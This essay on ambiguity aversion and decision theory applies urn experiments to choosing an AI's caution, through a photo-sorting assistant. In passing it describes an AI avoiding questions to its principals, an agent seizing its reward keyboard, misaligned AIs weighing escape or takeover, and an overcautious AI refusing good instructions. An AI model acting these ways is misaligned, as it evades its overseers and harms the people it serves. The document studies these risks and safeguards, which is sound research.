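Ellsberg's urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow. Suppose a player thinks every mixture is possible and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff, so her b is 1. Suppose also that a dollar counts as one unit of utility. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a slightly different urn and smaller prizes, but the same reasoning.

Before the draw, she values a $100 bet on red or yellow at $33.33, since there may be no yellow balls, and a $100 bet on black or yellow at $66.67, since exactly 60 of the 90 balls win. After the draw, someone looks at the ball and truthfully tells her it is not yellow. If the urn holds k black balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + k), which is lowest, at 1/3, when k is 60. The chance of black is k/(30 + k), which could be 0.

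| Bet | Lowest chance of winning before the news | Lowest chance after learning that the ball is not yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

She planned to bet on black and now bets on red, although the news, if anything, suggests that the urn has many black balls and few yellow ones. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider several ways she could deal with this reversal and find a drawback in each.

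She might not foresee that she will change her mind. Suppose she can have the red-or-yellow bet for free, or pay $1 for a contract that pays $100 on yellow and otherwise lets her choose red or black once she knows the ball is not yellow. She intends to choose black, so she values the contract at $65.67 after the $1 fee and buys it. But if the ball is not yellow, she picks red. Whatever the colour, she ends up a dollar worse off than if she had taken the free bet.

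If she does see the reversal coming, she would pay up to $33.33 to avoid hearing the news, even though it is true. If she commits to black or yellow before hearing it, she gets a bet worth $66.67 to her. If she hears it first, she knows she will end up with red or yellow, worth $33.33.

Or she could resolve to stick to her plan. Suppose yellow pays nothing at the start, and she can pay $30 to make it pay $100. If she pays, her best plan is to back black, which is worth $36.67 after the fee. If she doesn't pay, her best plan is to back red, which is worth $33.33. When the ball is not yellow, she has the same choice in both cases, $100 on red or $100 on black, except that in one she has already spent $30. Yet she backs black if she spent the money and red if she didn't, so her choice depends on a sunk cost, which economics teachers tell students to ignore.

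Hanany and Klibanoff have proposed a way to update beliefs that would support such a plan. The player stops considering any mixtures that would make her abandon it. Here she would have to rule out urns with fewer than 15 black balls, but only if she had paid the $30. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that her beliefs about the urn would then depend on what she had bought, even though the urn had not changed. Epstein and Schneider instead restrict their theory to cases in which news cannot cause a reversal, such as learning whether the ball is red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that people also receive news that can cause one.

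A player who gives each mixture a single probability avoids these problems, because when she updates by Bayes' rule, her choice after the news matches her plan.

An AI with a pessimism weight can have the same problem with uncertain values. Suppose the family's drive is full, and the AI must either delete near-duplicates or compress every file. Either choice would do irreversible damage if the family treasures every picture.

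| Value hypothesis | Probability | Delete | Compress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family wants space | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| The family wants order | 0.3 | 0 | 6 |
| The family treasures every picture | 0.1 | -40 | -40 |

With b at 0.2 and a at 0, deleting scores -6.4 and compressing scores -6.88, so the AI plans to delete. Then the family mentions that they do not treasure every picture. This rules out one possibility, and the other two now have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Deleting now scores 5.33 and compressing scores 6, so the AI compresses instead. It has become more cautious after good news because the two options used to have the same worst result, and now deleting has the lower one. An AI that looked ahead would see that it does better, by its own score, if it never asks the family what they treasure. An AI using expected value would delete in both cases and would have no reason to avoid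 asking.

### Which kind of consistency to give up

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, one of the replies to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi accepts the arithmetic but denies that it shows any irrationality. He starts from the known result that the sure-thing principle amounts to consequentialism (deciding only by what can still happen) together with dynamic consistency (carrying out one's plan). Anyone who breaks the principle must give up at least part of one of these, and he thinks no law of reason settles which. When Al-Najjar and Weinstein call the results embarrassing, he thinks they are reporting their own taste in theories.

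He points out that the player's options of hearing or refusing the news differ in more than information. The news is useless to her, since she has the same two bets to choose from either way. She is paying for the ability to commit to betting on black. If she could commit to any plan, news could never hurt her, because she could plan to ignore it.

He also changes the example so that the news becomes useful. Without it, she can bet either on red or yellow together, or on black alone. With it, she could plan to bet on black when the ball is not yellow and on yellow when it is, which gives her the better bet on black or yellow. That plan would be worth an extra $33.33 to a player who could keep to it. This player cannot, so she ends up with red or yellow whether or not she gets the news, and her lack of commitment exactly cancels its value.

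Siniscalchi compares the ambiguity-averse person to a smoker who throws his cigarettes away. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected that comparison because a craving is physical, whereas she can revise how she thinks about odds. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should give people all the time they need to revise their preferences, then take whatever remains as given. Both sides therefore rely on what preferences people would keep on reflection, and experiments can investigate that.

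He concedes that failing to foresee the reversal is irrational, and he shares some of the misgivings about dropping mixtures from consideration. In his own example, the urn has 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones, and a player learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's proposed rule, the player then treats red and black as equally likely if yellow would have paid, but treats their odds as unknown if yellow would have paid nothing. Two people with the same evidence but different bets would therefore disagree about whether the odds are known.

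Software can commit itself more easily than a person can, so a developer could get an AI to ask questions it would otherwise avoid by making it stick to its plans. The AI might then treat two families with identical wishes differently because of options that no longer exist. Siniscalchi is right that a person may knowingly accept such drawbacks, but it doesn't follow that a developer should build them into an assistant, especially one that has to ask people what they want.

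### Probabilities without evidence

The expected value rule needs probabilities, but Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that having them is not always rational. In their example, a public talk is titled "Cydophines and Abordites". You don't know what either word means, and someone asks you how probable it is that all cydophines are abordites. Savage's theory requires you to behave as though you had a definite answer, but any number you picked would be arbitrary.

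Savage's axioms only require that a person's choices be consistent with each other. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of them, however much evidence there is to the contrary. Gilboa and colleagues think that rational beliefs also need a justification, and that the two demands sometimes conflict. They describe a health official who must decide whether to give newborns a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, in unknown numbers. They don't think it would be rational to pick the probabilities arbitrarily and then act on them. The usual alternatives are to keep to standard practice unless there is good reason to depart from it, or to guard against the worst case. In their view, none of these approaches, including Savage's, is perfectly rational.

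They also find the sure-thing principle less compelling in some settings than in others. In the three-colour urn, the two bets share the event of drawing a yellow ball, which the player can see. With two urns, stating the violation requires an event such as "black from the known urn and red from the unknown one, or the reverse". The player draws from only one urn, so she never learns whether that event happened. An AI with several value hypotheses may be in the same position as the two-urn player, since the family may never discover how they would have felt about the action it did not take.

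A defender of expected value can reply that the AI has to choose what to do with the pictures, and any choice will suit some probabilities and not others. If the first two hypotheses keep their relative odds, deleting has the higher expected value whenever the probability that the family treasures every picture is below about 12.8 per cent. So the AI only needs to know whether the probability is above or below that figure. This is a good reply when the evidence points clearly to one side. But if reasonable estimates run from 5 to 20 per cent, the choice depends on a guess, and leaving the pictures alone is easier to justify.

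Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. In another reply, Nehring proposes that rational choice under ambiguity should aim at robustness rather than at avoiding ambiguity, and argues that robust choices can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. None of this supports copying human ambiguity attitudes. Gilboa and colleagues recommend caution because evidence is missing, which is a reason to examine the evidence, not the family's attitudes toward urn bets.

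### Caution learned in other settings

If ambiguity aversion is a mistake, we need to explain why so many people make it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that it comes from a good habit used in the wrong place. Someone who offers you a bet or a used car often knows more than you do and may be able to influence the odds. Wariness is sensible there, but people bring it into the laboratory, where nobody has tampered with the urn. On this account, the right degree of caution depends on whether the other party might exploit you. An AI should be wary of unclear instructions from a stranger who may be trying to do so, but it doesn't have that reason to be wary of the family, who have no wish to trick it into deleting their pictures.

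Halevy and Feltkamp proposed that ambiguity aversion comes from a different misplaced habit. Outside the laboratory, people often draw from the same urn more than once. Suppose an urn is equally likely to be all red or all black, and a player bets on red in two draws, returning the ball in between. She loses both bets half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the urn is evenly mixed. Avoiding the unknown urn is then ordinary risk aversion, and it is a mistake only when there is a single draw.

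Siniscalchi doubts that most subjects, across many countries and age groups, are misapplying a habit, and he notes that some experiments have tried to control for this. Also, if the explanation were right, people would give up the preference once they understood the situation, and it isn't clear that they do.

### Whether people change their minds

Slovic and Tversky tested this in 1974 with a problem devised by Maurice Allais. Its odds are known, so it tests the sure-thing principle without involving ambiguity. People choose between two lotteries, then choose again after both lotteries are changed in the same way. Someone who accepts the principle should not switch, but many people do. Slovic and Tversky gave each of 29 subjects a written argument against their choices and let them choose again. The most common pattern of choices still violated the principle.

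Their sample was small, and the choices were hypothetical. A larger replication, with 147 subjects and real money, gave much the same overall result, with 60 people breaking the principle before reading the arguments and 61 afterwards. But 32 of the 60 switched to obeying it after reading Savage's argument, and 33 of the other 87 switched to breaking it after reading the argument for Allais's side.

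Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) got a result more favourable to Savage by asking people about the sure-thing principle itself before showing them any lotteries. They found that 83 per cent wanted their choices to follow the principle, and that three-quarters of those people then broke it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict, 34 per cent of those who had broken the principle changed their choices to fit it, 16 per cent gave it up, and about half did neither.

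Many people seem to like the principle in the abstract but dislike some of what it requires, and which preference prevails seems to depend on how the experimenter presents the choice. This is a problem both for the view that ambiguity aversion would vanish on reflection and for the view that the choices people make on reflection are fixed.

### Two-stage lotteries

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, looked for the mistake in how people combine probabilities. His subjects priced bets on four urns of ten balls each. The first had five red and five black balls, and the second had an unknown mixture. The third had a number of red balls drawn at random from 0 to 10, each number equally likely, and the fourth was equally likely to be all red or all black. The chance of winning a bet on either of the last two urns is one half, the same as for the evenly mixed urn. Working this out is called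 reducing a compound lottery.

According to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's summary, 80 per cent of Halevy's subjects were averse to ambiguity, and 84 per cent failed to treat the two-stage lotteries as equivalent to the simple one. Of the subjects who did treat them as equivalent, 96 per cent were neutral towards ambiguity, while 95 per cent of the rest were averse to it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that people who understand probability have no ambiguity aversion, and that building the aversion into a theory of rational choice would be like revising arithmetic to fit the average answer to 2 + 2.

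Halevy describes his results more cautiously. Besides the neutral subjects, he found two groups whose attitudes to ambiguity and to two-stage lotteries were linked in different ways, each matching a different theory of ambiguity attitudes. Someone can also know that a two-stage lottery gives a one-half chance of winning and still dislike having the urn chosen first and the ball drawn second. So the link does not prove that ambiguity aversion is a calculation error.

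Later experiments disagree about how strongly ambiguity attitudes are linked to failing to reduce two-stage lotteries. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, found a much weaker link. Most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce these lotteries, so that failure need not make people averse to ambiguity. Almost a quarter of the subjects who did reduce them were not ambiguity-neutral, and all of these came from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the sample. They are the best evidence that ambiguity attitudes can be genuine preferences, because poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain their choices.

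The kind of uncertainty may matter too. In an experiment with students and policy makers, *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) found that attitudes to ambiguity and to compound uncertainty were much more closely linked when the second layer of uncertainty was subjective than when its chances were objectively given. Most subjects combined the given chances correctly as long as they were simple. This suggests that people are troubled more by odds that nobody has established than by having to multiply probabilities.

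Measurement error can make two attitudes look less closely related than they are. If half of the variation in each of two measures is noise, a perfect correlation between the underlying attitudes will appear as 0.5. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) corrected for this by measuring the same attitudes more than once among Caltech students, and the correction made the link between attitudes to ambiguity and to two-stage lotteries much closer. Noise may therefore explain some of the weakness of the link in other studies. But even a perfect correlation would not show whether the shared attitude is a mistake.

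Jabarian and Lazarus devised a bet in which avoiding ambiguity is harder to defend. A player draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of two colours, returns it, draws again, and wins if the colours match. If a share p of the balls is red, the chance of winning is p² + (1 - p)², which is 0.5 when the colours are evenly split and higher for every other mixture. The alternative is a bet with a known chance of winning of at most 0.5. Even the most pessimistic player should choose the unknown urn, because its worst case is at least as good as the alternative, yet more than half of their American subjects chose the known odds. They do not think misunderstanding explains most of these choices, and they conclude that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake.

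If so, the pessimism weight is the wrong way to copy these people. An AI given their b would take the unknown urn, because b adds weight to bad outcomes, not to ambiguity itself. The AI would match them on Ellsberg's bets but not on this one. Anyone who wants an AI to copy human ambiguity attitudes must then either copy an attitude that looks much more like an error or use a formula that does not reproduce what people do.

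The insensitivity index, which measures how weakly people's matching probabilities respond to changes in likelihood, raises a similar question. Henkel (2024) found that the index rises when people have more trouble assigning a single probability to an event, and that this trouble is unrelated to how much they dislike ambiguity. This suggests that the index reflects a person's knowledge as much as her preferences. An AI that copied her uncertainty would gain nothing if it had better information than she does, and would be overconfident if it had worse.

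### Actual or corrected preferences

Ambiguity aversion is probably part mistake and part preference, in proportions that vary from person to person and that nobody has measured well. A developer could copy what people do, including their mistakes, or copy what they would endorse after seeing the consequences, which requires someone to decide what counts as a correction. Gilboa and colleagues favour the second option in principle. They say that a theory of rationality, like a theory of morality, should describe how people would like to behave, which often differs from how they do behave.

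Partly correcting a principal's ambiguity aversion matters less when a disaster is possible, because even a slight aversion is enough to make the AI leave the family's pictures alone. If a principal's matching probability rose from 0.40 to 0.46 after she read the arguments, she would have lost more than half of her aversion, but the AI would make the same choice. The case for using expected value succeeds here only if almost all of the aversion is error, and the experiments do not support that claim.

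A developer also cannot settle the matter by declaring the whole ambiguity attitude a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test of rationality depends on whether the person regrets her choice, so the final judgment is hers, not an economist's. A developer who sets b to 0 without checking whether she regrets her choice is overriding her for her own good, which is the paternalism that the copying view objects to.

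A fairer procedure would show each principal what her answers imply, using the two-stage urn or a case in which her AI avoids asking her a question. It would also present the best argument on each side, since the replication with 147 people found that a single argument can push people either way. If she then chooses neutrality, the AI can use expected value with her consent. If she keeps her aversion, she has met the standard that Al-Najjar and Weinstein proposed, and their main reason for calling it an error no longer applies. The developer still has to choose the examples and their order, and the experiments suggest that these choices can affect her answer.

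## The case for setting the weight by safety and evidence

The third view treats the pessimism weight as an allowance for error, like the margin an engineer adds to the calculated load on a bridge. Because the AI's list of value hypotheses may be wrong or incomplete, the weight should depend on how likely such mistakes are and how much damage they would do, not on anyone's attitude to ambiguity, whether the family's or a language model's.

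Suppose the AI sorting the photo archive had thought of only two hypotheses, that the family wants space (probability 2/3) and that it wants order (probability 1/3). Deleting the near-duplicates would be worth 10 under the first and 8 under the second, for an average of 9.33, while moving them to a folder would be worth 3. Extra weight on the worst hypothesis would not protect the pictures, because deleting scores 8 even when b is 1. The AI also has to allow for wishes it has overlooked. Let q be the probability that neither hypothesis is right, and suppose deleting would then be worth -100. Deleting now scores (1 - q) × 9.33 - 100q, which falls below 3 when q exceeds about 0.058. Here q replaces b as the weight on the worst case, and the worst value is an estimate of the damage from a mistake nobody foresaw.

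Evidence can help set q. If a developer reviewed 1,000 finished jobs and found 30 in which the users' reactions fitted none of the AI's hypotheses, q would be about 0.03. The AI should then delete the near-duplicates unless an overlooked wish could make deleting them worse than about -200.

An advocate of expected value can rightly say that this is just expected value with another hypothesis added. The two views agree whenever someone can estimate q and the damage, but differ when nobody can, as with disasters so rare that 1,000 jobs would probably not include one. Researchers have proposed several ways to decide how cautious an agent should be in such cases.

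### Pessimism about unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent for settings where designers cannot list everything that might go wrong. The agent is a reinforcement learner, which receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to collect as much as it can over time. It begins with a very large set of world-models, each of which predicts the agent's next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. The agent gives every model a starting probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

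At each step, the agent takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a number that Cohen and Hutter call β. (This is not the β that stood for Alice's competence as a designer.) It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under those models and picks the plan for which this minimum is highest. So the agent always applies maximin, and β determines how many models it considers. With β at 0.95, it ignores only the least probable models, which together have a probability below 5 per cent.

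This makes β quite different from b. Suppose the AI used the same method on the original three hypotheses about the photo archive. With any β below 0.9, it would leave out the hypothesis that the family treasures every picture, and it would delete the near-duplicates no matter how much the family would mind. With β at 0.9 or above, it would include that hypothesis and move the pictures to the folder. Whether a hypothesis is included depends only on probabilities, so one just outside the set has no effect on the choice, even if the AI's action would be disastrous under it.

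The agent can also defer to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. Before each action, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the worst-case figure is zero for every plan.

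Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the permanent loss of the family's pictures. One of the agent's models matches the true world exactly until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, this zero-reward model and the true model make identical predictions, so no observation can distinguish them. (For the same reason, Alice's robot could not rule out that she dreads lava.) The probability of the zero-reward model therefore stays a fixed fraction, c, of the true model's. If β is high enough for the agent to include the zero-reward model, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses a plan with a better worst case or, if there isn't one, defers to the mentor.

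If w is the probability that the agent gave the true world at the start, the chance that it never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

1 - (1 - β) / (c × w)

Suppose w is 0.01 and c is 0.001. For the formula to guarantee 99 per cent safety, β must be at least 0.9999999. If the agent first watched the mentor for a long time and w rose to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

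Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, and the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

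The safety result is attractive because nobody has to describe the disaster in advance, or even recognise it when it happens. But the true world must be among the agent's models, and the β needed for a given event depends on c and w, which nobody knows. The results about reward hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes, and the calculations are feasible only when the set of models is very simple.

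Precedent is also an imperfect guide to safety. If the family once threw out pictures and later missed them, throwing out pictures has a precedent, so the theorem does not rule out the AI doing it again. An agent that avoids everything unprecedented will also avoid unprecedented improvements unless its mentor makes them first.

Cohen and Hutter's agent is uncertain about how the world works and what reward it will receive, but it then observes the reward. An AI that is unsure what the family wants may never see a number for how they feel. The closest case in Cohen and Hutter's paper is an informal argument about an agent whose operators type its reward on a keyboard. One world-model predicts that the reward will be whatever number someone enters, while another predicts that it will match the operators' satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is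 right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would not, because the second model predicts very little reward for doing so. These models differ about what success is, much as value hypotheses do. Cohen and Hutter offer the argument to motivate pessimism and do not claim to have proved it.

### Bounding the chance of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, want a guardrail that checks each action an AI proposes and blocks it if the chance of harm might be too high. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well, one of whom is right. Averaging their predictions could hide a serious danger if the one who is right is in the minority. A guardrail that uses the committee's highest estimate can never underestimate the true chance of harm.

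Real theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts. It finds the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's predicted chance of harm as its bound. Here is an invented example for one action.

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
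| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

Theory C has the largest product, so the bound is 0.90, although the average chance of harm is only about 0.11. If the developer accepts up to a 20 per cent chance of harm, the bound blocks the action, whereas the average would allow it. Suppose more evidence lowers the probability of C to 0.01 and raises the probabilities of A and B to 0.65 and 0.34. The products become 0.0065 for A, 0.017 for B and 0.009 for C, so B now sets the bound, which drops to 0.05. The guardrail therefore becomes less strict as evidence against C accumulates, without anyone adjusting a weight.

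Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound eventually becomes reliable if the observations are independent draws from the same source and the true theory started with a nonzero probability. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one. Any theory with a larger product of probability and predicted chance of harm must then predict a higher chance of harm than the true theory does, so the bound cannot be too low.

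Before that point, however, it can be. If C were true and the early evidence were misleading, the second calculation would approve an action with a 90 per cent chance of harm. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough. When observations depend on one another, as they do for an agent that learns as it acts, the bounds hold only with a certain probability. A developer who wants more confidence generally has to accept a looser bound, which blocks more harmless actions.

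They assume that somebody has specified what counts as harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that the AI's probabilities include its doubts about how to interpret the specification. That makes the method more relevant to the family's AI than it first appears, because whether deleting one of two nearly identical pictures counts as harm is a question about values that theories A, B and C could answer differently.

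### Alternatives that the data could not rule out

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent studied a similar problem, in which policymakers know that their model of the economy is only an approximation. They wanted policies that would work tolerably well if the model were somewhat wrong, but they needed a principled way to decide how wrong it might be. They chose to guard against alternatives that the available data could not easily distinguish from the model.

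They measure this with a detection-error probability. A statistician looks at a data set and decides whether the model or the alternative produced it, choosing whichever makes the data more likely. She can mistakenly pick the alternative when the model is true, or the model when the alternative is true. The detection-error probability is the average of the chances of these two mistakes. It is 50 per cent if she cannot tell the model and the alternative apart from the data, and it approaches zero as the difference becomes obvious.

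Suppose the AI has been moving near-duplicates to the separate folder, and its best estimate is that the family wants 10 per cent of them back. The table shows the detection-error probability for four higher rates, by how many pictures the family has already ruled on.

| Alternative rate | After 10 pictures | After 50 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 16% |
| 30% | 21% | 3% |
| 40% | 12% | under 1% |
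| 50% | 6% | under 1% |

If the developer sets the cutoff at 10 per cent, the AI must allow for a rate as high as 40 per cent after 10 pictures, but only 20 per cent after 50. Suppose that deleting a picture is worth 1 if the family would never have wanted it and -3 if they would, while moving it to the folder is worth 0. If the family would want a share p of the pictures, deleting one is worth 1 - 4p on average, which is 0.6 at the AI's best estimate of p. After 10 pictures, deleting is worth -0.6 at the highest rate the AI must allow for, so it keeps moving pictures to the folder. After 50, deleting is worth 0.2 at the highest rate, so the AI can start to delete.

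Setting the weight by evidence suits an AI that learns from its principals, because the AI becomes less cautious as it gets to know them. A fixed b copied from the family's bets on urns would keep the AI as cautious after 50 answers as after 10.

The method works less well for disasters that have never come close to happening. Cohen and Hutter's gloomy model agrees with the true one about everything so far, so the detection-error probability for the pair will stay at 50 per cent until E happens. The same is true of any model in which an untried action leads to ruin, until someone tries it. The AI therefore cannot use detection errors to decide which of these models to take seriously, and it still needs some judgment of how plausible they were to begin with.

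### Tuning by performance

A developer could instead test several attitudes and keep whichever gives the best results. Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, did this with a simulated sailing boat. Its broken rudder let it turn by only 0, 45 or 90 degrees, and it had to reach a goal on a 40-by-40 grid with reefs around the edge. At each step, the wind in any cell had a 10 per cent chance of shifting direction.

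The planner could draw only 500 samples from the simulator, far too few to learn the odds. It therefore kept a set of possible odds for each move, found the lowest and highest expected rewards under that set, and took a weighted average of the two, which is Hurwicz's rule. The weight on the higher figure, α, ranged from 0 (fully pessimistic) to 1 (fully optimistic). The experiment consisted of 500 trials with random starting points and goals, and compared the results with those of a standard planner that is neutral towards ambiguity.

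Moderate attitudes did best, earning up to about 10 per cent more reward than the neutral planner. The fully pessimistic setting could do significantly worse, while the fully optimistic one gambled too much. The boat spent more time in the reefs as α rose, but the neutral planner and the new planner at its most pessimistic both avoided them almost completely. In this test, pessimism therefore gave up reward without making the boat noticeably safer. A different pessimistic planner, from earlier work, often got stuck in the reefs, perhaps because its estimates were not very informative when the wind was so unpredictable.

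This study was small and used 2023 methods on a toy problem, so its best α is probably weak evidence about the best value in other settings. But it does show that a developer can choose an attitude to ambiguity by testing it, without measuring people's attitudes in urn experiments.

Tuning requires a score, however, and the sailing study had one because its designers decided how to score reaching the goal and hitting the reefs. To tune the AI that sorts photographs, a developer would have to invent families, decide what each of them truly wants, and see which b serves them best. That b would suit real families only to the extent that the invented ones resemble them. The tests may also miss rare disasters. An accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance per trial has about a 61 per cent chance of not occurring in 500 trials, and a developer who never sees it will choose too little caution.

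### Aversion to risk in resources

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill also want safety to determine an AI's attitude, but towards a different kind of uncertainty. They worry that an AI with goals its developers never intended might try to escape human control because it has little to lose. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it for its work. But if the AI maximised its expected resources and had a 50 per cent chance of taking over, they would have to offer it more than half the universe.

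Their proposal is to train AIs so that each extra dollar matters less than the last. As an example, they use the utility function

u(w) = 1 - e^(-0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, so a 50 per cent chance of taking over is worth at most 0.5, however much the AI would gain. If the AI sees a 51 per cent chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it $394, that promise is worth slightly more than 0.5, and the AI cooperates. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

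The risk-aversion value of 0.01 comes from what the safeguard has to do. A much more risk-averse AI would misbehave in a different way. At 0.1, it would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than accept a 51 per cent chance of an honest $394. At a value 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, the AI would still cooperate for about $3.94 million, which could be affordable if the AI is very capable. Developers could therefore end up far below 0.01 and still have a useful safeguard.

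This differs from a pessimism weight. The AI in their example knows the odds and has no doubts about its goals, though those goals may be wrong. An AI could be extremely averse to losing money and still have a pessimism weight b of 0 towards its principals' values, or the reverse. The utility function satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility, so a defender of expected value can accept it.

An AI can also be cautious for safety's sake and still copy human attitudes. Thornley and MacAskill want the AI to be risk averse about its own resources, but they think developers could still pay it to take whatever attitude the developers choose towards a user's money. They compare this with hedge funds, which pay cautious traders in ways that encourage bolder risks with the fund's money. A family's assistant could copy the family's attitudes when it handles their savings and still be too cautious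 about its own resources to rebel.

One objection is that the safeguard fails when it matters most, because an AI that is nearly certain it can take over will not settle for a payment it trusts less. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but they expect weaker AIs to come first, and they would pay those to reveal that their goals are wrong and to help with safety research. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the plan removes warning shots, because the only AIs that rebel will be those that can win. The reply was that an AI paid to provide evidence of its misalignment gives a similar warning without the damage. That seems only partly right, since a failed takeover would probably alarm far more people than evidence an AI was paid to provide.

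Another doubt is whether an AI trained on small gambles would stay cautious about enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it written choices with astronomically large ones. It chose the cooperative option about 2 per cent of the time before training and about 70 per cent after the best training methods. This is a big improvement, but a model that still rebels in nearly a third of such cases isn't safe, and a written test is a weak guide to what a much more capable AI would do with a real opportunity to rebel.

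### Who decides what risk is acceptable

This view still depends partly on someone's taste, because every method above needs a number that the evidence does not determine. Cohen and Hutter's designer must choose β, Bengio and colleagues must set an acceptable chance of harm, and the detection-error method needs a cutoff.

Suppose a million families use the photo assistant, and the developer lets it delete pictures whenever the chance of destroying something treasured is below 1 per cent. Up to 10,000 families could then lose pictures they treasure. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, at most 1,000 could, but the AI would leave more drives full and interrupt more people with questions. Developers can use evidence to estimate roughly how many families would suffer each kind of problem, but not to decide whether the space saved for the others justifies up to 9,000 more families losing pictures they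 treasure.

A defender can answer that choosing a limit on acceptable harm is a judgment societies already make for bridges and medicines, and that it has nothing to do with disliking unknown odds. This answer works for the limit itself, which a developer would need even if all the odds were known. The principals should also have a say in the limit, because they know best how much they would mind the loss.

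But the answer works less well for numbers that express how sure the AI must be. In the example of pictures moved to the folder, a cutoff of 30 per cent instead of 10 would rule out every rate except 20 per cent after 10 pictures, and the AI would start deleting at once, even though the family and the pictures are the same. A developer who chooses 10 per cent is less willing to act on thin evidence than one who chooses 30, and this is a difference in their attitudes to ambiguity. Setting the weight by safety and evidence does not remove such attitudes, but it does require developers to state theirs as a number that other people can criticise.

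### The cost of excessive caution

Too much caution can make an agent perform worse, so a developer who is unsure should not automatically pick the more cautious number. In early experiments cited by Cohen and Hutter, Gaskett found that always planning for the worst did a learning agent more harm than good. In Cohen and Hutter's design, raising β brings in more models that predict ruin, until every plan has a worst case of zero and the agent leaves each decision to the mentor. They prove that the agent defers only a finite number of times, but they cannot say how many.

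Deferring works if the mentor has time to answer. A family that asked for help with 20,000 photographs will not want to answer 20,000 questions, and people who have to approve many requests may stop reading them. Some tasks also leave no time to ask.

Doing nothing can also be the dangerous choice. Suppose the family's drive is failing while they are away, and the AI can save the pictures only by copying them to an outside company's servers. It gives a probability of 0.99 to the hypothesis that they would be delighted, in which case copying is worth 10, and 0.01 to the hypothesis that they care about privacy above everything, in which case copying is worth -40. Letting the drive fail is worth -30 under both hypotheses. Copying has an expected value of 9.5, but its worst value, -40, is lower than -30, so an AI that follows maximin lets the pictures disappear. So does any AI with b above about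 0.8 and a at 0.

Extreme caution can lead to drastic action. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that cares only about human welfare and is as risk averse about welfare as they want AIs to be about money. Such an AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because it slightly raised the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to wipe out humanity to prevent a tiny risk of something worse. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, and to make sure that an AI's concern for welfare stays within rules, laws and instructions.

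## How ambiguity attitudes are measured, and the average pattern

A developer who wants an AI to share its principals' attitude to ambiguity first has to measure that attitude numerically. The measurement may also be useful to a developer who would rather set the AI's weight on pessimism by safety and evidence, but who wants to know how far the AI will depart from the people it serves. Economists have several ways to measure ambiguity attitudes, but some of them confuse these attitudes with beliefs or with feelings about money.

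### Choices, prices and matching probabilities

The simplest method is to offer a choice like Ellsberg's. Suppose a woman wins €15 if she draws a purple ball, and she can draw from either an urn with 50 purple and 50 yellow balls or one with 100 purple and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Her choice shows whether she is averse to ambiguity or seeks it, but not how strongly.

Experimenters can also measure the size of the preference by asking a participant for her certainty equivalent, the sure sum she finds exactly as attractive as a bet. Say she would swap a bet on the known urn for €7.50 and a bet on the unknown one for €6. If she values money in proportion to the amount, the unknown urn is as good to her as a 40 per cent chance of the prize. Suppose her brother also finds the unknown urn as good as a 40 per cent chance, but the utility he gets from money is the square root of the amount.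 His prices are €3.75 and €2.40. Her price for the unknown urn is 20 per cent lower than for the known one, and his is 36 per cent lower, although both would give up the same 10 points of probability to avoid the unknown urn. The difference comes entirely from how they value money.

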